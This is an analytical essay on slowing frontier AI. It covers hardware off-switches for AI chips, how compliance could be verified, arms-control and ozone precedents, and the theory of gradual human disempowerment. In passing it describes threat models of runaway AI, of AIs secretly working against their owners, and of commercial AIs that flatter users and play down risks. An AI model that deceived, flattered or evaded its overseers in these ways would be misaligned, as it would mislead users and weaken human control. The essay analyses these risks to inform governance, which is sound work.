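Many people at AI companies want a way for all developers to slow down together. About 1,337 employees signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Clark reproduces in *Import AI 467*. They included the chief executive of Anthropic and chief scientists or co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The signatories fear that once AI can automate AI research, progress may become too fast for anyone to understand or control. They write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole.

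The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means for a slowdown, but they do not call for an immediate one. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes the difficulty as "a giant collective action problem". The signatories' first-hand experience of the pressure makes their account of it more credible. Critics may still suspect their employers' motives, since a limit on everyone could benefit the companies that are already ahead.

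Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the idea further in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed letting outside evaluators work inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating between countries. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A company can admit evaluators without falling far behind, but if it slowed down alone, it would lose its lead to a competitor. Competition law may prevent rivals from agreeing on a common pace without government approval.

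On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. If all six comply, none can gain an advantage by skipping the audits. But the accord is voluntary, so in the game's terms a company that breaks it faces no penalty. Internal controls may also make a company more careful without making it slower.

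The U.S. and Chinese governments have also agreed to talk about "super intelligence." Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the first meeting was due by November. According to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), China described the dialogue as an important pathway for advancing AI, which gives little indication that it is eager to slow down.

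Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed the aims of the talks before travelling to China in November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that the two countries wanted to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods of testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Both governments would have to take part in all of these. A warning channel, for example, could ease the security dilemma without concessions from either side, by stopping one from mistaking the other's runaway AI for a deliberate attack.

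Bessent said afterwards that Trump and President Xi had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. At a summit in Shenzhen the same month, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. On 22 November, however, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he could hardly imagine people keeping control of an AI a thousand times smarter than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

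None of the steps taken in 2026 commits a company or a government to slow down if its rivals do. Such a promise would also be hard to check. Shapley writes in Daedalus that reconnaissance satellites let each nuclear power monitor the other's weapons without sending inspectors. Negotiators could limit large missiles because satellites could count them, but warheads were too small to count this way and their numbers kept growing. Satellites can find a large data centre today but cannot show whether its chips are training a more powerful AI.

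## A pause built into AI chips

Buterin would make a slowdown checkable by building a way to pause into AI hardware. He wants his other defences to work whether or not rivals trust each other, but this one would carry out an agreement between them. It is therefore much closer to Weinberg's hope that technology can make political progress easier than to Morozov's picture of engineers redefining political problems as technical ones.

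### Three signatures a week

Under Buterin's scheme, makers of industrial AI hardware, the kind used in data centres, would add a trusted chip to every unit. The hardware would keep running only if the chip received digital signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.

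The same three signatures would work for every device in the world, so the bodies could not keep one army's computers running while everyone else's stopped. A legal order to shut down could more easily exempt the armed forces. Buterin suggests that the hardware could require proof that the signatures were published on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter, to make it easier to check that all devices were getting the same ones.

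The aim is to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years, for example if an AI close to superintelligence started doing things that risked a catastrophe. In *d/acc* Buterin argues that a year of "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. Until then, the switch would be only a small burden on developers. Consumer hardware would be exempt, and he expects the nuisance of getting a weekly signature to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to laptops. He also thinks a limit on hardware will stay useful longer than a rule about training costs, since the quality of AI has depended heavily on compute through several generations of the technology.

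He admits that this stopgap has limits. A task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years, and the scheme doesn't cover laptops.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a similar device in engineering detail. Thousands of small circuits inside each AI chip would control parts of its ordinary work. Each circuit generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, who signs it and returns it as a licence. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance of operations, which then falls by one with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, that part of the chip stops. Ten thousand such circuits would take up about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

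Permission has to expire because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. A smuggled chip would stop working when its permission ran out. Each of Petrie's licences fits one circuit's random number, so an authoriser could supply one owner and refuse another. Buterin gives up that flexibility so that everyone is treated alike. Petrie leaves open who should authorise the chips, which is the hardest part of Buterin's scheme.

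### What has to exist first

With the hardware in place, a pause would take effect within a week. It would also be easier to check than a limit on training. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted from prohibited computation. If every chip is supposed to be off, inspectors only have to check whether any are running, and electricity meters can help them do so.

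But governments must first agree to require the device, and manufacturers must fit it. Older hardware will lack it. If compute doubles every six months and nobody retires old chips, the share of the world's industrial compute that the switch can stop is

share = c × (1 − 2^(−t/6))

where c is the share of new hardware that carries the device and t is the number of months since makers began fitting it. If all new hardware carries it, the switch can stop 90 per cent after about 20 months and 99 per cent after about 40. If makers leave it out of 5 per cent of new hardware, reaching 90 per cent takes about 25 months and 99 per cent is impossible. A single large chipmaking country outside the treaty could therefore defeat the plan.

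Engineers also have to finish the device. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that a related technology, chips that securely meter their own computation, would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely. On that schedule, a device begun at the end of 2026 would be in wide use between 2032 and 2034. That could be too late for the case Buterin designed the pause for, in which superintelligence might be about five years away. Petrie had earlier proposed a version that could be ready sooner, using security features chips already have, but it would protect less against physical tampering.

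The pause itself would also cause harm by stopping most of the AI that businesses and hospitals use. It would stop the tools that now find and repair software flaws as well, so the people building defences during the pause would lose some of their best equipment.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that their chips could soften this by always permitting some baseline of computation, such as work on small clusters with slow network connections, or running models that the authorities have already confirmed to be safe. Somebody would have to decide which models are safe, and could use those decisions to favour friends.

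### Any one body can stop everything

The hardware needs all three signatures to continue, so a single refusal stops it. The table compares this rule with two looser ones. It assumes that each body has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly refusing in a given year and a 50 per cent chance of refusing in a real emergency, and that the three decide independently.

| Signatures needed to continue | Refusals needed to stop | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year | Chance of a stop in a real emergency |
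|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 5.9% | 87.5% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 of 3 | 3 | under 0.001% | 12.5% |

Buterin's rule makes a pause likely when the world needs one, but it also causes a wrongful pause about once every 17 years. Bodies that answer to the same governments would tend to refuse or give way together, so the three rules would differ less in practice.

The central political question is therefore which bodies hold the keys, and Buterin does not name any. A body led by countries with few AI chips would lose little from a stop, so it could demand concessions in return for its weekly signature. A body that depended on the leading AI power for its budget might keep signing however great the danger. Any one body could also extend a pause indefinitely, because the hardware cannot detect that two years have passed and restarts only when all three sign. A country that had secretly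 freed its own chips from the device could pressure one body to keep everyone else's switched off.

Other designers have tried to prevent this. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are proposed tamper-resistant processors that would sit beside an AI chip and report on its use or enforce agreed rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes requiring a set number of parties to approve rule changes, so that no single party can impose excessive restrictions. Aarne and Petrie describe the reverse of Buterin's rule. A licence from any one of several major states would keep a chip running, so all of them would have to agree to disable it. They prefer to require unanimity for new rules but let a majority extend existing ones, so that no single state could make demands by threatening to block an extension.

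It is surprising that Buterin, who distrusts central control, gives each body more power to stop computing than *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) does. In his defence, his bodies could only stop everyone at once, so they could not punish a dissident or a small company by switching off its machines alone. The paper allows for licences signed by any, most or all of a group of governments. Engineers can build the hardware for any of these rules, so the choice between them remains political.

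### How far verification has come

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check what large groups of AI chips are doing. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. States could start using the human methods with relatively little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work. It will probably be possible to circumvent the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The paper, from the research organisation RAND, had not been formally peer reviewed.

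Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most useful for treaties are the least mature. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show who used how many chips. Software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power and network use, but only in tests where nobody tried to hide it. Nobody has yet built a working prototype of tamper-proof metering. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise expect most methods to need years of research. They add that physical access can often replace missing technology, since inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Governments would have to let them in, so an agreement needs more political will when the technology is less mature.

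Finding hidden chips may be the first task to become impossible. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposed agreements. They think inspectors can control known data centres, if necessary by cutting the power. Governments can also track new chips, because very few companies make them or the machines that produce them. Existing chips are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has located facilities housing just 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. As developers learn to do more with less compute, smaller and less visible sites become dangerous.

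Expiring permission would help with hidden chips, because those with the device would stop like any others when their permission ran out. It would not stop researchers from finding ways to use less compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore considers how governments might check compliance with a ban on the research itself. Such checks would intrude much further into people's work than a switch in a data centre.

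In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models how long a verified pause between two countries could last. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the longer a country waits to cheat, the faster it can advance and the less time its rival has to respond. Stronger monitoring can still deter cheating, but eventually it costs more than the countries gain from cooperating, which happens after 18.9 months in Gan's example. If both countries also carry out verified safety research, the agreement lasts 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

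These figures depend on assumed values and a six-month lead, so they are an illustration, not a forecast. They do suggest that one year is a much safer target than two. A reliable chip switch might slow Gan's clock by keeping the newly added compute idle.

### Location tracking in American law

By early December 2026 a much milder measure was close to becoming American law. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. An early draft gave the department 180 days to act (US House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). A House committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. That version allowed a year and accepted periodic on-site audits as one form of compliance, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip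 Security Act* (2026). Congressional leaders later cleared the measure for inclusion in the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but neither house had yet passed the final package.

On 30 November, before any law required it, Nvidia said it would make some overseas cloud companies use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 processors. That is about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count.

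Both measures are meant to stop smuggling. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A register of chips could later serve a treaty, but its present purpose is to keep the United States ahead. Buterin objects to export controls because they place trust in one side and not the other. Congress has also been careful to avoid an off-switch. *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's defence of the bill, quotes a clause saying that nothing in the bill requires a "kill switch". American politicians are now willing to track chips, but they might not let an international body turn them off.

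### Listening for nuclear tests

The history of nuclear test bans is a good check on the view that technical devices distract from politics. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban in 1958. Aircraft could collect radioactive debris from atmospheric tests far away, but underground tests produced only tremors, which were easy to confuse with earthquakes. That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and agreed that a worldwide network of stations could identify underground explosions down to about 5 kilotons. New American data soon made this look optimistic. The governments then argued over how many suspicious tremors inspectors could investigate on site each year. Washington eventually asked for seven visits, and Moscow offered no more than three.

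The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory, but it still allowed underground tests. The negotiations had given the United States a reason to pay for better seismology, including about 120 standard stations around the world. In 1974 the two superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. American officials later accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, partly because their analysts had not allowed enough for the rock under the main Soviet test site, which transmits shock waves better than the rock in Nevada. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's site, and two years later the 1974 treaty came into force with new verification rules.

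Seismic monitoring developed alongside the negotiations. It was too weak to support a complete test ban in 1963 but good enough by the 1990s. It widened what diplomats could agree to limit, rather than displacing diplomacy as a critic of technological fixes might have feared. AI agreements lack a signal as convenient as the tremor from an underground explosion, which other countries can detect whether or not the country testing cooperates. A switch built into chips is meant to make up for this, but it requires chipmakers to cooperate from the moment they build the hardware.

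### Replacing CFCs

For the ozone layer, most of the technology came after the agreement. Spray cans were the exception, because cheap alternatives to CFCs already existed and the United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and air conditioners. DuPont, the largest producer, had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but wound down the search around 1980, because the candidates cost more and no law required anyone to buy them. In 1986 it said it could supply substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market.

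Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, committing members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Commercial production of the most important new refrigerant began about three years later. With substitutes on the way, governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. Substitutes made joining more attractive, as did the protocol's restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out and a fund that paid poorer members' extra costs from 1990. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

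Both sides of the argument about solutionism can learn from this order of events. The substitutes did not remove the need for politics, because companies had little reason to develop them until governments threatened to act. But political change without substitutes would have meant asking people to give up refrigerators, and the treaty would probably have been weaker. Weinberg's warning also applied, because many of the new gases warm the climate, and governments had to agree in 2016 to reduce those too.

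The most powerful AI has no comparable substitute. The closest equivalent would be to let everyone keep using existing models during a pause. That is an argument for Aarne and Petrie's permanent baseline over switching off nearly everything, even though the baseline would be less simple than Buterin's rule.

### Good verification without agreement

Better verification does not always lead to agreement. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 with plans for more than 300 monitoring stations. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, when some senators doubted that anyone could verify it. In 2006 the monitoring network detected North Korea's first nuclear test, an explosion of less than one kiloton, but the Senate has not voted on the treaty again. The treaty is still not in force because it lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs, including that of Russia, which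 withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The need for verification can lead a country to refuse an agreement. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Inspectors who check a data centre might learn military or commercial secrets. Baker and colleagues want technology that verifies claims without revealing the underlying data. This would reduce the problem, but much of the technology still needs development.

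Some of the reluctance comes from doubts about whether the other side would pause. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and said he did not know, partly because China might not pause. Reliable verification would meet that objection, and Scher and Thiergart hope it will help bring about agreements, as it has before. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" made of technical controls, chip tracking and law, but does not assume that the political will already exists.

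Aarne and Petrie give a simple model of when two rival powers would keep an agreement. Suppose the present balance of power is worth 1 to each, winning the AI race is worth v, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If a race carries a risk r of catastrophe, and the first power to break the agreement has a 75 per cent chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs, breaking it is worth 0.75 × v × (1 − r). Each power keeps the agreement if this is below 1. Perfect verification would remove the head start and lower the chance of winning to 50 per cent. The table shows how high each power must believe the risk to be to keep the agreement, with and without perfect verification.

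| Value of winning (v) | Risk needed with a head start | Risk needed with perfect verification |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | above 11% | none |
| 2 | above 33% | any |
| 3 | above 56% | above 33% |

Verification can make a stable agreement possible between governments with modest ambitions. But a government that values victory three times as much as the present balance will still race unless it believes that racing has at least a one-in-three risk of catastrophe. Chips cannot give a government that belief, and Aarne and Petrie think that governments are unlikely to adopt anything like their scheme until they are convinced that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

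## Losing human influence without an attack

Governments with Buterin's chip switch could stop an AI that seemed about to cause a catastrophe. It would be much harder to know when to use the switch if people lost control of their future through many ordinary decisions, none of which looked like an emergency. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control this way. *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* summarizes the core of the argument. Economies, states and cultures serve people mostly because they depend on people, and that reason weakens if AI can do the work instead.

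Gradual disempowerment can happen without an attack, even in Buterin's broad sense of the word. When a firm lets software do its accounts, the firm saves money, its customers may pay less, and the software works as its owner intends, so there is no attack for defensive technology to block.

### How institutions come to depend less on people

Workers spend their wages on things they want, so firms have to make those things. Consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of American GDP, and workers have received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. If AI did most of the work, much of that income would no longer go to workers, and firms would have less reason to produce for households.

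Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A human expert takes years to train, but a firm can copy a trained AI for the price of the computing power. Employers also pay social security contributions and follow safety rules for people but not for software. Students and employers add to the pressure when they stop investing in skills they think AI will soon take over. People might still grow richer for a while as their share of economic decisions shrinks. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people could no longer afford necessities.

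Governments depend on citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Partly because they need skilled workers and willing recruits, governments have built schools and extended political rights. Even a dictator needs police, and police officers can refuse an order. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken that check and make a revolt harder to organise. If AI also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might be unable to follow them without an AI's help.

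In a less familiar argument about culture, Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, songs and customs as things that compete to spread from person to person. A belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems can write, pass on and act on ideas, an ideology could survive without human followers. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make Llama 3.1, an unrelated model, behave like Sydney. The harm was small, but the case suggests how a pattern might spread because machines reproduce it easily.

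These systems may not restrain each other. Voters could press the government to protect jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and so win rules that let them replace more. Culture can help these companies if people come to see handing work to AI as normal or admirable. A remedy in one area can also worsen problems in another. If a government taxes AI firms and supports everyone who has lost a job, people can still eat, but they then rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

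### A government that no longer needs its workers

Suppose a government raises 100 units a year. At first, 80 come from taxes on people's work and 20 from taxes on AI firms, and later the shares are reversed. Spending 3 units on schools raises revenue from taxes on work by 5 per cent, and spending 3 units on power lines for data centres raises revenue from taxes on AI firms by 5 per cent. All these figures are assumptions.

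| | Mostly taxes on work | Mostly taxes on AI firms |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from work | 80 | 20 |
| Revenue from AI firms | 20 | 80 |
| Net return on 3 units for schools | +1 | −2 |
| Net return on 3 units for power lines | −2 | +1 |
| Loss if a strike stops a quarter of the revenue from work | 20 | 5 |
| Loss if a firm paying half of the AI taxes leaves | 10 | 40 |

Voters can still remove the government at the next election. But better schools no longer pay for themselves, and ministers have more to fear from one company leaving than from a large strike.

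The law could restore some of the old incentives. Suppose citizens owned enough of the AI firms to receive 150 units a year in dividends, which the government taxed at 40 per cent. It would then collect 60 units from dividends, 20 from work and only 20 directly from the firms. If a quarter of citizens refused to pay, it would again lose 20. They would have this leverage only if they paid the tax themselves, since they could not withhold money that the firms had already deducted. The schools would still lose 2 units, because dividends do not depend on how well educated the shareholders are, so ownership would not give the government a financial reason to develop citizens' abilities.

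A constitution could also make the tax on AI firms lapse every year unless an elected parliament renewed it. Voters could then cut off 80 units through parliament. Reserving part of the revenue for schools would protect spending on them, though ministers short of money would be tempted to repeal the rule. All these arrangements rely on fair elections and on officials who obey the law.

### What oil states show

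Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare this future with countries that live on oil or minerals. The governments of such countries earn little by educating their people, and many neglect them. Drago and Laine suggest watching how much of a state's revenue comes from companies, and would take a rise towards the levels of resource states as a sign that the "intelligence curse" had arrived. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country.

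Their own examples show that this share is a poor guide by itself. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining. Yet Norway has one of the highest standards of living in the world and a public fund worth more than $300,000 per person, while almost three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy when it found oil, whereas Congo has a long history of war and authoritarian rule. Drago and Laine cite research that found most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies, and it is a good reason for them to write the rules before the money arrives.

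Some autocrats have also been generous. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head, slightly above $8,000 a year. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine draw on the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who explain such differences by how much rulers fear losing power. A ruler with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons might have much less to fear. Rulers with oil income also still need people to staff the army and the ministries, while rulers with AI might not.

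### Does d/acc change the incentive?

Buterin has written that civilisations in which humans take a secondary role would outcompete the others. He proposes building AI as a tool, then linking it ever more closely to the people who use it. These proposals could help by giving firms and governments a reason to keep people involved, or by equipping those who remain involved.

AI tools can make people more capable without obliging firms to employ them. Suppose a task costs €50 when a clerk does it with an AI tool and €10 when an autonomous agent does it alone. A firm will choose the agent unless something adds more than €40 to the agent's cost. In *d/acc*, Buterin hopes that making users liable for harm would favour "mecha suits for the human mind" over independent AI. Liability could make the agent the more expensive option where it might do serious damage. But an agent that does the accounts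 correctly causes no harm that a court would recognise, so liability would not save the clerk's job. A tax on autonomous agents or a legal duty to keep a person in charge could save it, but the firm would lose the €40 saving.

Brain-computer interfaces could more plausibly change the incentive, at least in theory. If a person closely linked to an AI did better work than the AI alone, employers would want such people. Buterin also mentions simpler devices, such as virtual reality and sensors that read the electrical activity of muscles, and he hopes that interfaces will let people convey thoughts to one another in more detail. But a faster connection is useful only if the person still contributes something. Drago and Laine imagine a company in 2030 that finds its AI works faster and better without people involved, and a better interface would not help its staff. Buterin also acknowledges that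 the leading projects in this field are proprietary, so people who merged with AI might depend on a manufacturer for part of their thinking.

AI models that run on a person's own computer spread control more widely. In Buterin's picture of 2042, an open-source assistant on the user's own device helps choose safe restaurants during an outbreak. A similar assistant could compare job offers or explain a new law without sending the user's data to a company. Open models also make it harder for a few AI companies to charge whatever they like. But an employer can replace an accountant with an open model as easily as with a closed one, and probably more cheaply, so local models affect who profits from automation more than whether it happens.

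### Avert, diffuse, democratise

Drago and Laine borrow Buterin's idea of choosing which technologies to build first, but they mainly target the incentive to replace people. They want AI to spread power, as they believe iron once did. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford the best weapons, and that elite ruled. Iron was common enough to equip whole armies, and power then spread and inequality fell.

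Their programme first aims to avert catastrophes with defences much like those of d/acc, partly because a disaster would give governments an excuse to centralise power. They then want to diffuse AI, first by building products that make workers more productive and later by giving everyone an AI that acts for them. Finally, they want to democratise institutions to keep them responsive to ordinary people.

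Products that help workers would change the incentive for as long as a worker with AI outperforms AI alone. Drago and Laine want to extend that period so that many people can acquire capital, skills and businesses before it ends. They accept that human work will eventually become less competitive, leaving people mainly to own, delegate and decide what they value. In the long run, their plan depends on ownership and political rights, which a product cannot guarantee. It also depends on companies choosing to build products that help workers, even though full automation might be more profitable.

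Drago has a commercial interest in this approach. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing privacy-preserving AI. This is a reason to look for independent evidence, though it does not make the argument wrong.

### How replacement might unfold

Drago and Laine predict that large companies will replace office workers from the bottom up. Companies would first hire fewer beginners, because AI can do the simplest tasks and nobody has to be dismissed. Lay-offs would then move up through the middle ranks, perhaps prompted by a recession, until only the top executives remain. A few companies might replace them too.

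They say regulation, trade unions, sceptical managers and the cost of running AI could all slow this down. Software companies might automate quickly, while industries that depend on prestige or personal relationships might keep their senior staff much longer. The forecast is hard to test early because a fall in the hiring of beginners would fit it, but firms also hire fewer beginners when interest rates rise or when they have recently hired too many.

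Rising wages are also weak evidence that workers are safe. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it can do every task. Drago and Laine mention another version, in which AI never becomes able to do some tasks and wages fall sharply but later recover.

The software repairs of 2026 offer some evidence about delegation to AI. AI agents found many flaws and drafted many patches, but people still had tens of thousands of possible flaws to check. In much of this work, people had delegated the search and kept the final judgment. They may stop checking if AI becomes reliable enough to make it unnecessary. Software is also only one field, and the backlog does not show how many jobs AI has replaced. Delegation is only an indirect measure of influence, since a manager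 who delegates a task may still decide what it is for.

### Who would actually lose power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes its author calls very rough, makes a strong economic objection. Even if people stopped earning wages, somebody would still own the companies and machines. If AIs earned nothing, all income would go to these owners, who could have AIs invest it for them. If AIs did earn wages, competition between easily copied AIs might keep those wages low, and governments could tax them at more than 50 per cent.

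On this view, the likely dangers are that a few people gain nearly all the power or that AIs secretly work against their owners. The leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would not calmly give up control if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. The author guesses that either danger is about ten times more likely than a world in which engineers solve the technical problem of aligning AI but everyone still loses power.

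The objection weakens the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it gives little reassurance to people who own no shares. Defenders of the original argument also reply that ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it. Unlike a worker, someone who lives entirely on dividends has no wages with which to rebuild lost savings. People can also keep formal power but lose real influence. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. Critics of this example point out that English kings lost their power through civil war and revolution as well as gradual change. If people lost power to AI through similar conflict, there would be an attack, and d/acc's defences would matter.

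The same notes also sketch a version of the threat meant to be more convincing, in which nobody has to seize power. Around twenty companies compete to sell AIs that flatter their users and play down long-term risks. People who worry about this use AI less, so their share of the economy shrinks, while everyone else adopts beliefs that justify their own behavior. The scenario requires most people to ignore good evidence for years, which is possible but a lot to assume.

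In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises the argument on sociological grounds. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the loss of human influence but leave out the opposition that would slow it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to poison training data, and American screenwriters have struck for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects different outcomes in Europe, China and the United States, because their institutions differ so much. Fear of advanced AI might cause serious conflict before the technology arrives.

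He is right that people would probably resist such a slide, but their resistance might fail. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Screenwriters had that leverage in 2023, but they would have much less if studios could produce films without them. This also weakens the suggestion in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people can wait and deal with the problem as it emerges. They would understand the problem better later, but they might have less power to fix it.

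### Tools for people who still have leverage

Critics of solutionism are right that no device can settle taxation, ownership and voting rights, which are political matters. Sarewitz and Nelson's first rule is that a good fix must contain most of what produces the result. Here the result depends on who owns the machines and whom the government has to please, which are not properties of the software.

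Technology could still help people defend their position. Kulveit and colleagues want AI delegates that represent individuals faithfully, along with better tools for bargaining and forecasting. One example is a conditional prediction market, where people bet on what will happen if a law passes and get their money back if it doesn't. Voters could compare the incomes that bettors expect with and without a law on AI dividends. The comparison would be imperfect because parliament might be more likely to pass the law when incomes were rising anyway.

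Better measurement would also help, since a government cannot tax the income of AI systems fairly without knowing how large it is. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how complex legislation has become. They would also require AI systems to produce work that citizens and officials can understand and check.

There is not yet a political solution to gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it, and they expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. A country that kept people in charge of its economy could fall behind one that did not, so the limits would need international agreement, as in the race between AI developers. Drago and Laine hope that AI will eventually make such cooperation easier, but expect it to replace workers first.

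Bargaining tools can achieve less if they arrive after a government's revenue from taxing work has fallen. In the example of the two tax systems, a strike by a quarter of workers cost the first government 20 units and the second only 5. If AI delegates helped organise a strike that all workers joined, the second government would lose 20 as well. But if its taxes on work had already fallen to 2 units, a strike by every worker would cost it only 2.
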